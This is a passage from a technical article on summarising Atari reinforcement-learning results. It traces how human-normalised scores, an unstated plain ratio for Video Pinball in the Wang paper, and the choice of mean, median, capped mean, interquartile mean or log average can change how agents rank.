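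The absolute value rarely matters in practice, since the human outscores random play in every game of both no-op tables. Its drawback is that it can hide a faulty baseline: a reader who sees −2,670% for an excellent agent will know at once that something is wrong, but could mistake +2,670% for a very good result. When the human average is below random play, it is better to report the raw scores and either leave the game out of the normalised results or measure a new human baseline.

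### Dividing by the human score alone

Wang and colleagues handled Video Pinball in yet another way and didn't say so. Their best agent for the game averaged 479,197 points with no-op starts, and they print a normalised score of 2,712.2%. This is 479,197 ÷ 17,667.9, the agent's score divided by the human's, with no random baseline in either part of the fraction. The full formula gives

(479,197.0 − 16,256.9) ÷ (17,667.9 − 16,256.9) = 462,940.1 ÷ 1,411.0 = 328.09,

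or about 32,809%. All five of their agents got the same treatment. In the table, "duelling" refers to the paper's own network design, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. "Prioritised" refers to the replay of badly predicted experiences.

| Agent | Average points | Printed score | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 196,760.4 | 1,113.7% | 12,793% |
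| Double DQN | 309,941.9 | 1,754.3% | 20,814% |
| Duelling | 98,209.5 | 555.9% | 5,808% |
| Prioritised | 282,007.3 | 1,596.2% | 18,834% |
| Prioritised and duelling | 479,197.0 | 2,712.2% | 32,809% |

Apart from small rounding differences, DQN's printed percentages follow the full formula in every game except Video Pinball. Using the full formula for that game too would nearly double the best agent's mean over the 57 games.

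The exception may have begun with the human-starts test, where the full formula breaks down, and then carried over to the no-op results. This is a guess, but Wang and colleagues did use the plain ratio in both tests. As a result, their paper disagrees with the Double DQN paper, even though Hado van Hasselt co-wrote both. Both papers report that the tuned Double DQN averaged 367,823.7 points from human starts, and both give the same reference scores, but the normalised score is 7,220.51% in the Double DQN paper and 2,351.6% in the Wang paper.

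The plain ratio's one advantage is that it is easy to interpret, since 2,712% means the agent earned about 27 times as many points as the human. But random play, which should score 0%, scores 92% on this scale with no-op starts and 131% with human starts, which would count as superhuman by the usual convention.

A reader can test for this kind of exception whenever a paper prints both raw and normalised scores. Solving the formula for the random baseline gives

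random = (s × human − agent) ÷ (s − 1),

where s is the normalised score as a plain number. For the best agent in the table, s is 27.122, and the result is −0.3 points. Within rounding, that is zero, where the paper's own table of references has 16,256.9.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, by van Hasselt and colleagues, seems to make the same exception without stating it. The paper tests a method that adjusts automatically to the size of a game's rewards, so rewards no longer need to be clipped to between −1 and 1. It reports that this method raised Double DQN's mean normalised score over 57 games by 34 percentage points. The paper's raw scores reproduce that figure only if Video Pinball uses the plain ratio. With the formula in its appendix, the mean instead falls by about 256 points, because the new agent's average score in Video Pinball dropped from 309,941.9 to 56,287.

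### Measuring an improvement against the stronger reference

Wang and colleagues were aware that a tiny difference in some games can turn into hundreds of percentage points. To compare their duelling agent with Double DQN, they used a different measure:

improvement = 100% × (new agent − old agent) ÷ (the higher of the human and old agent − random baseline).

If the old agent is better than the human, its lead over random play becomes the denominator. In Double Dunk, the duelling agent averaged 0.1 points and the old agent, Double DQN, averaged −5.5. The difference of 5.6 points is 255 percentage points of human-normalised score. The new measure divides it by Double DQN's 13.1-point lead over random play, which gives an improvement of 43%.

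This also handles Video Pinball, where the random baseline is higher than the human one. From human starts, the duelling agent averaged 110,976.2 points and the tuned Double DQN averaged 367,823.7. The denominator is Double DQN's lead over random play, 347,371.7 points. The result is −74%, which is reasonable for an agent that scored less than a third as many points as Double DQN.

Keeping the human score in the formula prevents the opposite exaggeration when both agents are weak. Wang and colleagues give the example of one agent at 2% of human level and another at 1%. Dividing by the weaker agent's lead over random play would make the stronger agent look twice as good, but their measure gives an improvement of one percentage point.

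The measure compares one agent with one other agent, so results from papers with different comparison agents can't go in the same table. It also helps with a small gap between the random and human scores only if the comparison agent is well above human level. In Double Dunk, the denominator would stay at 2.2 points if the comparison agent played no better than the human.

### High human scores and results near zero

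When the human average is very high, most agents get low normalised scores. In Private Eye, the DQN of 2015 averaged 1,787.57 points, twelve times the 146.7 averaged by the DQN in the Wang paper, but their normalised scores are 2.5% and 0.2%. An agent that went from 100 points to 5,000 would have learned a good deal about the game, but its normalised score would rise by only 7 percentage points.

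Montezuma's Revenge looks similar in a results table, but the cause is different. All five of Wang and colleagues' agents averaged exactly zero points, the same as random play. Subtracting the random score from an agent's score therefore gives zero, so the agents would have scored 0% even if the human average had been 50 points instead of 4,753.3.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that agents get stuck in games like Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture because a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first positive reward. Until then, an agent that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from, and random exploration rarely gets that far. Skiing is difficult for a related reason. The agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it has to work out which much earlier actions added time.

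"Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" reports that MuZero and R2D2, among the best agents of the time, exceeded 100% in 51 and 52 of the 57 games, often by a wide margin, but often failed to learn at all in the remaining games. Agent57, which adjusts how much it explores during training, was the first to pass 100% in all 57. A learning agent could therefore reach the high human averages, and the earlier scores near zero reflected real failures.

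A normalised score slightly above zero can also reflect little skill. In Pitfall!, random play loses points and averages −229.4, while the human averaged 6,463.7. The duelling agent averaged 0.0 points, which gave it a normalised score of 3.4%. An agent could get the same score by finding a safe place and staying there. In Private Eye, an agent would need nearly 2,400 points to reach 3.4%.

### Score ceilings

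Some games have a maximum score, which sets a maximum for the percentage as well:

highest possible score = 100% × (maximum points − random baseline) ÷ (human baseline − random baseline).

A perfect score of 21 in Pong normalises to 118% (41.7 ÷ 35.3) with the Wang table and 139% with the 2015 table. In Boxing, where a knockout at 100 points ends the match, the maximum is 833% with the Wang table and 2,379% with the 2015 table. The maximum depends on how well the human played, so it is a poor measure of how hard a game is to master.

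Agents that score close to a game's maximum are hard to tell apart. In Pong, where the maximum is 21 points, the five agents in the Wang paper averaged between 19.5 and 21.0, or 114% to 118% after normalisation. Even a much better algorithm could not score above 118%.

Other games have no practical limit on the score. The agent with both prioritised replay and the duelling network averaged 375,080 points in Asterix (4,520%) and 104,368.2 in Gopher (4,831%). These percentages are high because the agent earned more than 40 times the human's points in each game, not because the human-random gap is small, as it is in Double Dunk. The human averaged 40 times as many points as random play in Asterix and nine times as many in Gopher.

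A human-normalised score can fall much less than it can rise, because in most games an agent can't do much worse than random play. Adding the duelling network to the prioritised agent raised its human-normalised score in Asterix from 378% to 4,520%, a gain of more than 4,100 percentage points. In Seaquest, the same change cut the agent's average raw score by about 96%, from 26,357.8 points to 931.6, but its human-normalised score fell by only 61 percentage points.

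## Taking the mean and the median across games, and why they disagree

Most papers summarise an agent's human-normalised scores with a mean, a median or both. The mean is often about three times the median for the same agent, and the two can rank a pair of agents in opposite orders. Both effects occur because the mean and the median give different weights to individual games.

### What one point is worth in the summary

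Let a be an agent's raw score in a game, r the random baseline, h the human baseline and N the number of games. The mean is

mean = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (a − r) ÷ (h − r),

where Σ means adding up over all the games. The baselines are the same for every agent, so this is a weighted sum of raw scores minus a constant:

mean = Σ w·a − Σ w·r, with w = 1 ÷ (N × (h − r)).

The difference between two agents' mean human-normalised scores is the sum of their raw-score differences, each multiplied by that game's weight, because the constant from the random baselines cancels. The mean is therefore still a kind of average of raw points. Each game's weight depends on the gap between its human and random scores, and is large when the human scored only slightly higher than random play.

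With the Wang table's references and 57 games, raising the mean by one percentage point takes very different numbers of points:

| Game | Human-random gap | Extra points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| Boxing | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| James Bond | 273.8 | 156 |
| Video Pinball | 1,411.0 | 804 |
| Seaquest | 41,986.3 | 23,932 |
| Private Eye | 69,546.4 | 39,641 |

The mean gives the normalised scores of all 57 games equal weight. But agents can score thousands of percent in some games and can't get far past 100% in others, so a few games largely determine the mean.

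The median is the score of one game, the 25th in order of score out of 49 or the 29th out of 57. A change in another game's score affects the median only if that score moves past the middle one, and then a different game takes the middle place. The middle game usually differs from agent to agent.

### An eight-game example

Suppose three agents have these human-normalised scores, in percent:

| Game | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
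|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| 6 | 130 | 100 | 130 |
| 7 | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| 8 | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |
| **Mean** | 125 | 570 | 138.75 |
| **Median** | 100 | 80 | 100 |

B's mean is more than four times A's, but its median is lower. A scores higher in four games, B scores higher in two, and they tie in two. Game 8 accounts for 500 of the 570 percentage points in B's mean. Without it, A would also have the higher mean, 85.7% to 80%.

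Agent C is the same as A, except that it has learned something about the two games A could hardly play. For anyone interested in general ability, that is probably the most important improvement in the table. The median stays at 100% because both scores started below the middle and remained there. Raising A's score on game 4 from 90% to 100% would have lifted its median to 105%.

The mean does go up for C, by 13.75 points. B could get the same increase by going from 4,000% to 4,110% in game 8.

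### A published reversal

In results that Wang and colleagues published for 57 games with no-op starts, their prioritised agent has a higher mean than their duelling agent (434.6% against 373.1%) but a lower median (123.7% against 151.5%).

Their per-game scores show where the prioritised agent's lead of 61.5 points comes from. Six games account for more than all of it:

| Game | Duelling | Prioritised | Effect on the prioritised agent's lead in the mean |
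|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 468.8% | 1,869.8% | +24.6 |
| Video Pinball | 555.9% | 1,596.2% | +18.3 |
| Double Dunk | 866.5% | 1,723.3% | +15.0 |
| Gopher | 717.5% | 1,495.6% | +13.7 |
| Demon Attack | 3,335.0% | 3,941.6% | +10.6 |
| Assault | 846.5% | 1,433.7% | +10.3 |
| The other 51 games together | | | −31.0 |

The duelling agent scored higher in 37 games and the prioritised agent in 19, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Without James Bond, Video Pinball, Double Dunk and Gopher, the duelling agent has the higher mean. In all six games both agents were far above the human, so the prioritised agent's advantage on the mean comes mostly from extending leads it already had.

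The median ranks the two agents in the same order as most of the individual games, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two medians come from different games. The duelling agent's median is its score in Kung-Fu Master, and the prioritised agent's is its score in Tutankham. The medians differ by 28 points, yet the prioritised agent did better in Kung-Fu Master, by 174.9% to 151.4%, and trailed by only 4.4 points in Tutankham. The median of the per-game differences is a nine-point lead for the duelling agent.

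The mean doesn't have this problem, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the differences. This lets readers trace a lead in the mean to particular games, as in the table above.

In the same paper, the mean and median also rank two agents differently under human starts. The agent that combines prioritised replay with the duelling network has by far the highest mean, at 567.0% against 343.8% for the plain duelling agent, but its median is slightly lower, at 115.3% against 117.1%. Asterix and Gopher account for 155 of the 223 percentage points between the means. The combined agent scored higher in 30 games and the duelling agent in 27.

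### What one denominator does to the table

Wang and colleagues' published means depend on the plain ratio they used for Video Pinball. The recalculated means below use the full formula for that game and leave the other 56 scores as published. These means are not from the paper.

| Agent | Published mean | Recalculated mean | Mean without Video Pinball | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 227.9% | 433% | 212% | 79.1% |
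| Double DQN | 307.3% | 642% | 281% | 117.8% |
| Duelling | 373.1% | 465% | 370% | 151.5% |
| Prioritised | 434.6% | 737% | 414% | 123.7% |
| Prioritised and duelling | 591.9% | 1,120% | 554% | 172.1% |

With the full formula, the mean for the duelling agent, the paper's main contribution, drops from 66 points above Double DQN's to about 177 points below it, even though the duelling agent outscored Double DQN in 46 of the 57 games. In the recalculated column, Video Pinball accounts for more than half of the mean for DQN, Double DQN and the best agent.

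The published medians in the last column stay the same under either formula. Every agent's Video Pinball score is well above that agent's median with the plain ratio and further above it with the full formula, so the middle game doesn't change.

Leaving the game out gives the same order as the published means, which suggests that the duelling agent is rightly ranked above Double DQN. But a reader who applied the paper's stated method consistently would get the opposite ranking from the mean. The fact that the plain ratio gives a more sensible ranking is not enough to show that it was the right choice.

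The sign of one game's score can affect the mean as much as a missing baseline. In the human-starts results from van Hasselt and colleagues, the tuned version of Double DQN has a mean of 475.2% over 49 games. That mean counts Video Pinball as +7,220.51%, but the formula as written gives −7,220.51%. Using the negative score would cut the mean to about 180%. The median would fall only from 116.7% to 112.6%, because Freeway would replace Beam Rider as the middle game.

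### Double DQN's lead over DQN

The no-op results in the Double DQN paper have no such irregularity, but Video Pinball still strongly affects them. Van Hasselt and colleagues report means over 49 games of 241.1% for DQN and 330.3% for Double DQN, so Double DQN's mean is 37% higher.

Vitaly Kurin checked this in a 2017 blog post, *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*. When he removed Video Pinball, Double DQN's lead in the mean shrank to 19%. The published figures confirm this. DQN scored 2,539% in that game and Double DQN scored 5,165%, and without it their means are about 193% and 230%.

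Double DQN is still ahead, so the check doesn't overturn the paper's claim, but it shows that one of the 49 games accounted for 60% of the difference between the means. Kurin asked what a reader should learn from such a summary, though he agreed that the median should be robust to this kind of problem. The medians were 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

### A median is one game's score

DQN's median of 93.5% is its human-normalised score in Fishing Derby, but the same raw score comes to 171.5% with the baselines from the Wang table.

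Changing the Fishing Derby score alone, however, could move the median only within a range of about five points. DQN's nearest scores on either side were 92.7% in Up and Down and 97.5% in Enduro. If the Fishing Derby score rose above 97.5%, by any amount, Enduro would become the middle game and the median would be 97.5%. If it fell below 92.7%, Up and Down would become the middle game and the median would be 92.7%.

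The median protects against one bad human baseline, but it offers much less protection when many baselines change, as happens when the whole table is replaced. Normalising the same 49 raw scores with the Wang table lowers DQN's median from 93.5% to 79.3%, and the middle game becomes Ice Hockey. The mean falls from 241% to about 212%.

Small improvements in the right games can also move the median. DQN fell short of the human tester by 6.3 points in Fishing Derby and by about eight in Enduro. Matching the tester in those two games would have raised DQN's median to exactly 100%, which could have been reported as median human-level play. The same improvement would have raised the mean by less than 0.2 percentage points.

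Fan (2021) argues in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that researchers can get a high median and a poor mean by tuning an algorithm's settings for games whose scores are near the middle. The DQN figures show that this is arithmetically possible, but not that anyone has done it. Tuning for two games would also usually change the scores in others.

### The Zaxxon case

Researchers knew about the mean's weakness before anyone used the professional tester's scores as the human baseline. The 2013 paper that introduced ALE compared five learning agents on a scale based on 37 simple baselines. One agent, LSH, which used a general-purpose hashing method to compress the screen into a smaller set of features, looked far better than the other four on the average baseline score.

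LSH's apparent advantage in the mean came entirely from Zaxxon and disappeared in the median. LSH averaged 3,365.1 points in that game, while the best of the simple baselines averaged only 2.0. If the worst baseline scored zero, LSH's normalised score was about 1,680, where 1 meant matching the best baseline.

LSH did poorly in game-by-game significance tests. It was significantly better than an agent called BASS in 17 games and significantly worse in 36, and it was also worse than two of the other three agents in more games than it was better.

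Using a human baseline fixes the problem in Zaxxon. The human in the Wang table averaged 9,173.3 points there, so LSH's score would be about 36% of human level. But this works only if the human scores much higher than random play. The human did not do so in Video Pinball and Double Dunk, and those games then distorted the mean as Zaxxon had in 2013.

### Criticisms of both statistics

*The Reactor* (Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) argued against relying on either the mean or the median. Reactor was a DeepMind agent designed to learn with little training time and little play. An appendix explains why the paper's tables include more than normalised scores.

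They object to the mean because it gives extra weight to games that computers play well and people play badly. They name ten games that typically explain more than half of the variance between algorithms: Assault, Asterix, Breakout, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Gopher, Phoenix, Star Gunner, Up and Down, and Video Pinball. Five of the six games behind the prioritised agent's lead are on that list, and the sixth is James Bond. The ten games account for two thirds of the published mean of Wang and colleagues' best agent, although they make up less than a fifth of the test set.

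They object that the median effectively ignores the easiest and hardest games. The agents they had in mind had medians between 100% and 250%, so scoring 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge counted the same as scoring zero, because both scores are below human level and therefore below the median.

Reactor averaged 2,643.5 points in Montezuma's Revenge, or 56% of human level, and 1,597.5 in Venture, or 135%. A version that learned only average returns, instead of their full distribution, averaged zero in both games. Reactor's median across games was 187%, and it would have been the same if Reactor had also scored zero in these two, because both scores were already below the median.

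Gruslys and colleagues use Montezuma's Revenge as an argument against the median, but the mean does little better. Going from zero to 2,643.5 points, in a game at which most earlier agents had failed, adds slightly less than one percentage point to a 57-game mean. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the simpler version outscored Reactor by 23.0 points to 11.4. That difference adds more than nine percentage points, about ten times as much, although both agents were far ahead of the human.

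The same insensitivity extends beyond one hard game. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), a paper on training one model to play many Atari games, points out that a median can stay the same when an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. Setting the 28 lowest of the 57 game scores for Wang and colleagues' duelling agent to zero, the level of random play, would leave its median at 151.5% and lower its mean only from 373% to about 339%, a loss of 9%.

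### What each statistic is good for

The best argument for the mean is that every game contributes to it. An improvement on any game, easy or hard, raises it, and a reader with the per-game scores can see where a lead came from. Fan adds that the median describes only an agent's middling performance, not its best. His example of the mean's main fault is Go-Explore, an agent built for games with rare rewards, which had a higher mean than Agent57 although it failed in games such as Breakout and Boxing.

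The median has a stronger case than the mean for comparing agents on a broad set of games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls the median more relevant because outliers strongly affect the mean, especially games where an agent is superhuman. The paper is discussing scores normalised to human world records. The problem is at least as serious with an ordinary human baseline, because agents can exceed it by much more.

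Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median, since they serve different purposes. This is sensible, and a large gap between them is a useful warning that a few games dominate the mean. But neither responds much to progress on the games where an agent does worst, so a paper still needs to print the individual scores.

The choice of summary measure doesn't always change the conclusion. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* compared models trained on all the available play with models trained only on expert play, and their order was the same on the median as on the paper's main summary measure.

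### Gaps in recent results

Large gaps between the mean and the median are still common. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports both for five agents after 10 million frames of training, with ten runs per agent. The agents include ULD, the paper's own method; DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it; and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN.

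| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 374% | 125% |
| ULD | 254% | 96% |
| Rainbow | 108% | 40% |
| DQN | 25% | 12% |
| PPO | −9% | 1% |

Rainbow's result could be reported as slightly above human level on average (the mean) or as 40% of human level in a typical game (the median). ULD's mean is also above 100% and its median below. Some of the gap between them comes from Atlantis, where ULD averaged 556,845 points. With the Wang references, that is about 3,360% of human level, which adds 59 percentage points to a 57-game mean.

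Bad results can also pull the mean down. PPO, a widely used learning method, averaged 2,000 points in Atlantis, where random play earns 12,850, so its human-normalised score was about −67%.

The weights are also very unequal on Atari 100k, although its 26 games include neither Double Dunk nor Video Pinball. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a learning method of that name, normalises its Atari 100k results with the same human scores as the Wang table. With those reference scores, raising the 26-game mean by one percentage point takes about 3.1 extra points in Boxing or about 18,100 in Private Eye.

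Changing the set of games can change the median even when the agent and its scores stay the same. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a median of 127.5% over 56 games from a single training run. Over the 49 games for which all its comparison agents had published scores, the median was 21 percentage points higher. According to the paper, no agent does well on several of the seven extra games after so little training. If all seven fall below the old median, the new median is three and a half places further down the ranking, where the scores happened to be much lower. The paper gives the shift as a reason to be cautious when comparing single-run Atari summaries across papers.

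Some recent papers report the mean and median alongside other summary measures. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports four measures for its ten-game comparison. Its main results use each run's average score over the last tenth of training. When the paper instead averages over all of training, its agent, Wayfarer, does relatively better on the mean and matches or beats DreamerV3 on all four measures.

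## Choosing a summary that one game cannot dominate

The eight-game example can also test alternatives to the mean and median. Agent B is somewhat worse than A in four games but scores 4,000% in another, and C has the same scores as A except that the two lowest are raised to 60%. Someone interested in general ability would probably rank C above A and A above B, but neither the mean nor the median gives that ranking.

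### Capping each game at human level

The capped mean counts any score above 100% as exactly 100%:

capped mean = (1 ÷ N) × Σ min(s, 100%),

where s is the human-normalised score in one game and N is the number of games. It gives 70% for A, 63.75% for B and 83.75% for C, which is the order we wanted. B's 4,000% now counts no more than A's 400%, while C gets full credit for its 110 points of improvement. The cap works in one direction only, so a score far below zero can still pull the average down.

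A version of this measure appeared in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced IQN, an agent that learns the whole distribution of its future rewards. The paper credits Joseph Modayil with the idea and calls it the human gap. With human level written as 1,

human gap = (1 ÷ N) × Σ min(1, max(1 − s, 0)).

This is 1 minus the capped mean, except that scores below random play count as zero. Lower values are better. C51 and QR-DQN, in the table below, are earlier agents that also learn a distribution of rewards.

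| Agent | Mean | Median | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 0.334 |
| Prioritised | 434% | 124% | 0.178 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 0.152 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 0.165 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 0.144 |
| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 0.141 |

Rainbow has the highest mean and median, but IQN has the smallest human gap. The paper concludes that Rainbow's remaining advantage comes entirely from games in which both agents are superhuman. That fits the numbers, but IQN's lead is only 0.003, which a difference of about 17 percentage points in one of the 57 games could produce. The difference in human gap between C51 and QR-DQN is larger, and C51 has the smaller gap despite its lower mean and median.

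Judging by the published scores, the measure is an average over all 57 games. The paper describes it as how far below human level an agent falls in the games where it underperforms, which could suggest an average over those games alone. Applying the formula to the DQN scores from Wang and colleagues gives 0.34 when averaged over all 57 games, close to the published figure, and 0.59 when averaged over only the 33 games below human level.

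Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a similar measure, the optimality gap. It is the average shortfall from a target score, normally 100%, so A, B and C have gaps of 30, 36.25 and 16.25 percentage points. They calculate it from individual training runs instead of each game's average score. If an agent scores 50% in one run of a game and 150% in another, its average is 100% and the human gap is zero, but the optimality gap is 25 points.

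Scoring further above the target does not improve either measure. That is reasonable if the goal is human-level play, but it makes both measures useless for comparing agents that reach the target in every game. Agent57 passed 100% in all 57 games, so its capped mean is 100%, and no later agent can have a higher one.

### Capping at the world record

One way to restore some room at the top is to raise the ceiling. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, did this when they introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of each game and practises inside it. They replaced the human baseline with the human world record and capped each score at 100% of the record:

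clipped record mean = (1 ÷ N) × Σ min((agent − random) ÷ (record − random), 1).

They rejected the median because it is insensitive to poor results, which they thought also wasted computing time on games that can't affect the score. They objected to the mean because the human player had done poorly in a few games (they named Crazy Climber, James Bond and Video Pinball), so agents could easily get enormous percentages there. They switched to world records, which helped, but added the cap because agents could still beat some records easily.

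| Agent | Median, human baseline | Mean, human baseline | Mean, world record | Clipped mean, world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 215% | 1,133% | 44% | 28% |
| IQN | 129% | 885% | 21% | 21% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 912% | 17% | 17% |
| C51 | 109% | 770% | 15% | 15% |
| DQN | 65% | 284% | 12% | 12% |

More than a third of DreamerV2's record-normalised mean came from the portions of its scores above the human world records. The choice of summary also changes whether IQN or Rainbow ranks higher, since Rainbow leads on the median and the ordinary mean but IQN leads on the two record-based measures. Hafner and colleagues write that Rainbow leads only on the median, but their table shows it ahead on the ordinary mean too.

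"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" gives its best evidence against the ordinary mean in an experiment that removed parts of a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2. Removing layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a neural network at a steady scale, cut the mean from 1,133% to 595%. But the median rose from 164% to 166%, the record mean rose from 36% to 38%, and the clipped record mean stayed at 25%. A reader who saw only the mean would have concluded that layer normalisation was responsible for nearly half of the agent's performance.

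The clipped record mean gives little credit for ordinary competence. In the score table of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the human reference player averages 13% on this scale. The Asteroids record is 10,506,650 points and the human average is 47,389, so going from random play to human level adds only 0.4 percentage points in that game. In Boxing, where the record is 100 points, the same progress adds about 12. Clipping limits how much any one game can raise the mean, but games with very high records can still contribute almost nothing. Two of the 55 games also had no registered record, so Hafner and colleagues filled in values they considered reasonable.

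### The interquartile mean

Instead of limiting high scores, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops them, along with the low ones. With K scores in ascending order,

IQM = the mean of scores K÷4 + 1 to 3K÷4,

rounding when K isn't a multiple of four. For agent A, this leaves 60%, 90%, 110% and 130%, with a mean of 97.5%. B gets 75%, and would still get 75% if its 4,000% became 40,000%.

C's IQM is also 97.5%. The games in which C improves on A were in A's bottom quarter, and their scores rise only to the level of A's third-lowest score, so the middle half of the scores is the same. Like the median, the IQM can therefore stay the same when an agent improves in its worst games, though this affects a smaller part of the test set. Setting the 28 lowest scores of Wang's duelling agent to zero, as in the previous section, leaves its median at 151.5% but cuts its IQM from 201% to 147%, and its capped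 mean by a larger proportion, from 81% to 51%.

To compute the interquartile mean (IQM), Agarwal and colleagues pool the scores from all training runs, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest. Five runs in each of 26 games give 130 scores to sort, and some of a game's runs may be kept while others are dropped. Taking the IQM of the 26 game averages instead can give a different answer. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the pooled version chiefly because it varies less than the median when there are only a few runs.

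### Percentiles and score curves

A paper can report several percentiles instead of choosing one part of the distribution. If we define the 25th percentile as the median of the lower half of the scores, it is 35% for A, 25% for B and 60% for C. C's improvement, which did not show up in the median or IQM, shows up in this percentile.

A score curve goes further and covers every threshold. For a threshold t, it gives

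F(t) = (number of scores above t) ÷ (total number of scores).

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 of 8 games | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 225% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C's curve is never below A's, so C is at least as good as A at every threshold. Because A's and B's curves cross, which of them is better depends on the threshold that matters to the reader. Agarwal and colleagues note that crossings are common when there are many games, so the curves often don't show which agent is better overall.

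The curve also shows how several summaries are related. If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve is the mean, and the area up to 100% is the capped mean. Agent A's curve stands at 7/8 from 0% to 10%, 6/8 up to 60%, 5/8 up to 90% and 4/8 up to 100%. Multiplying each height by its width gives

10 × 7/8 + 50 × 6/8 + 30 × 5/8 + 10 × 4/8 = 70.

The optimality gap is the area above the curve over the same range. The median is the threshold at which the curve passes one half.

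The 2013 ALE paper based such curves on each game's average score. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the score from every training run, so one extreme score can move the curve by no more than that run's share of the total.

The number of games at or above human level is one point on the curve, and it depends on the threshold chosen. Wang and colleagues report that their duelling agent reached human level in 42 of 57 games. In their printed scores, 37 games are at 100% or more and 42 are at 75% or more. Mnih and colleagues had used 75% as the threshold, so Wang and colleagues probably did too.

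### Geometric means and logarithms

Computer engineers faced a similar problem when they rated machines by their speed on a set of programs relative to a reference machine. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. The arithmetic mean can rank the same two machines differently when the reference machine changes.

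The same thing happens with game scores. Suppose agent P leads random play by 100 points in one game and 400 in another, while agent Q leads by 200 in both. The ranking depends on the human:

| Human's lead over random play | P's scores | P's mean | Q's scores | Q's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 points | 100%, 100% | 100% | 200%, 50% | 125% |
| 200 and 200 points | 50%, 200% | 125% | 100%, 100% | 100% |

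The geometric mean multiplies the N scores and takes the Nth root. It is 100% for both agents in both rows. The human's leads come out as a common factor:

geometric mean of scores = (geometric mean of agent's leads) ÷ (geometric mean of human's leads).

When we divide one agent's human-normalised score on a game by another's, the denominator (the human score minus the random score) cancels. Replacing the 2015 human table with the Wang table therefore could not change a ranking based on geometric means. This would remove one of the most troublesome features of the ordinary mean, which is that its rankings can depend on the choice of human scores.

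Subtracting the random score removes part of this advantage, because each agent's lead over random play depends on the random baseline, which doesn't cancel when one lead is divided by another. If two agents lead random play by one and two points, lowering the random baseline by one point makes the leads two and three, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5.

Zeros and negative scores, which never occur with running times, are a bigger obstacle. If an agent only matches random play in one game, its geometric mean is zero, however well it does in the others. A and B would both get 0%, and C about 110%. All five of Wang's agents would get zero because of Montezuma's Revenge. A negative score can make the product negative, and its root then has no sensible meaning.

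The usual repair is to set negative scores to zero, add 1, average the logarithms and convert back:

L(s) = log₁₀(1 + max(0, s)), and log average = 10^(mean of L) − 1.

With s in percent, A gets 53%, B 63% and C 111%. C is now clearly first, but B is still ahead of A, again because of game 8. B's tenfold advantage there is 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, more than twice A's combined advantage in the four games where A did better. Without game 8, A would lead B, with about 40% to B's 35%. Taking logarithms makes it harder for one game to dominate, but doesn't prevent it.

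The added 1 also makes the ranking depend on the units. If human level is written as 1 instead of 100, the same formula gives A 99%, B 148% and C 121%, and B moves into first place. The added 1 also stops the human baseline from cancelling, because it is a fixed share of the gap between the human and random scores. A paper that reports a log average therefore needs to state its units as well as its formula.

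### Predicting the median from three or ten games

Logarithms are more useful for estimating the 57-game median from a few games. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) wanted to make Atari results affordable for smaller research groups. They estimated that training Rainbow once on each of the 57 games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and costs about $10,700 to $35,800.

They collected published results for 62 algorithms, each with scores on at least 40 games, and converted the normalised scores with the function L above. Then they tried every set of five games and fitted the weights that best predicted the converted median. They left out a constant term so that a random player would get 0%. The winning set became Atari-5. The best three of its games form Atari-3:

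L(median) ≈ 0.3706 × L(Battle Zone) + 0.5133 × L(Name This Game) + 0.1015 × L(Phoenix).

Raising 10 to the power of the result and subtracting 1 gives the estimated median in percent. Atari-10 works the same way with ten games:

| Game | Weight | Game | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 0.1888 | Amidar | 0.0825 |
| Phoenix | 0.1643 | Frostbite | 0.0691 |
| Name This Game | 0.1287 | Q*bert | 0.0592 |
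| Kung-Fu Master | 0.0986 | Bowling | 0.0559 |
| Double Dunk | 0.0852 | River Raid | 0.0486 |

The typical error is about 14% of the median for Atari-3, 10% for Atari-5 and 7% for Atari-10. Name This Game alone gives an error of 27%, which is lower than the 39% from the seven games in the first DQN paper. The choice of games matters more than the number. Pong and Tennis are almost useless as predictors, probably because most algorithms easily reach the maximum score.

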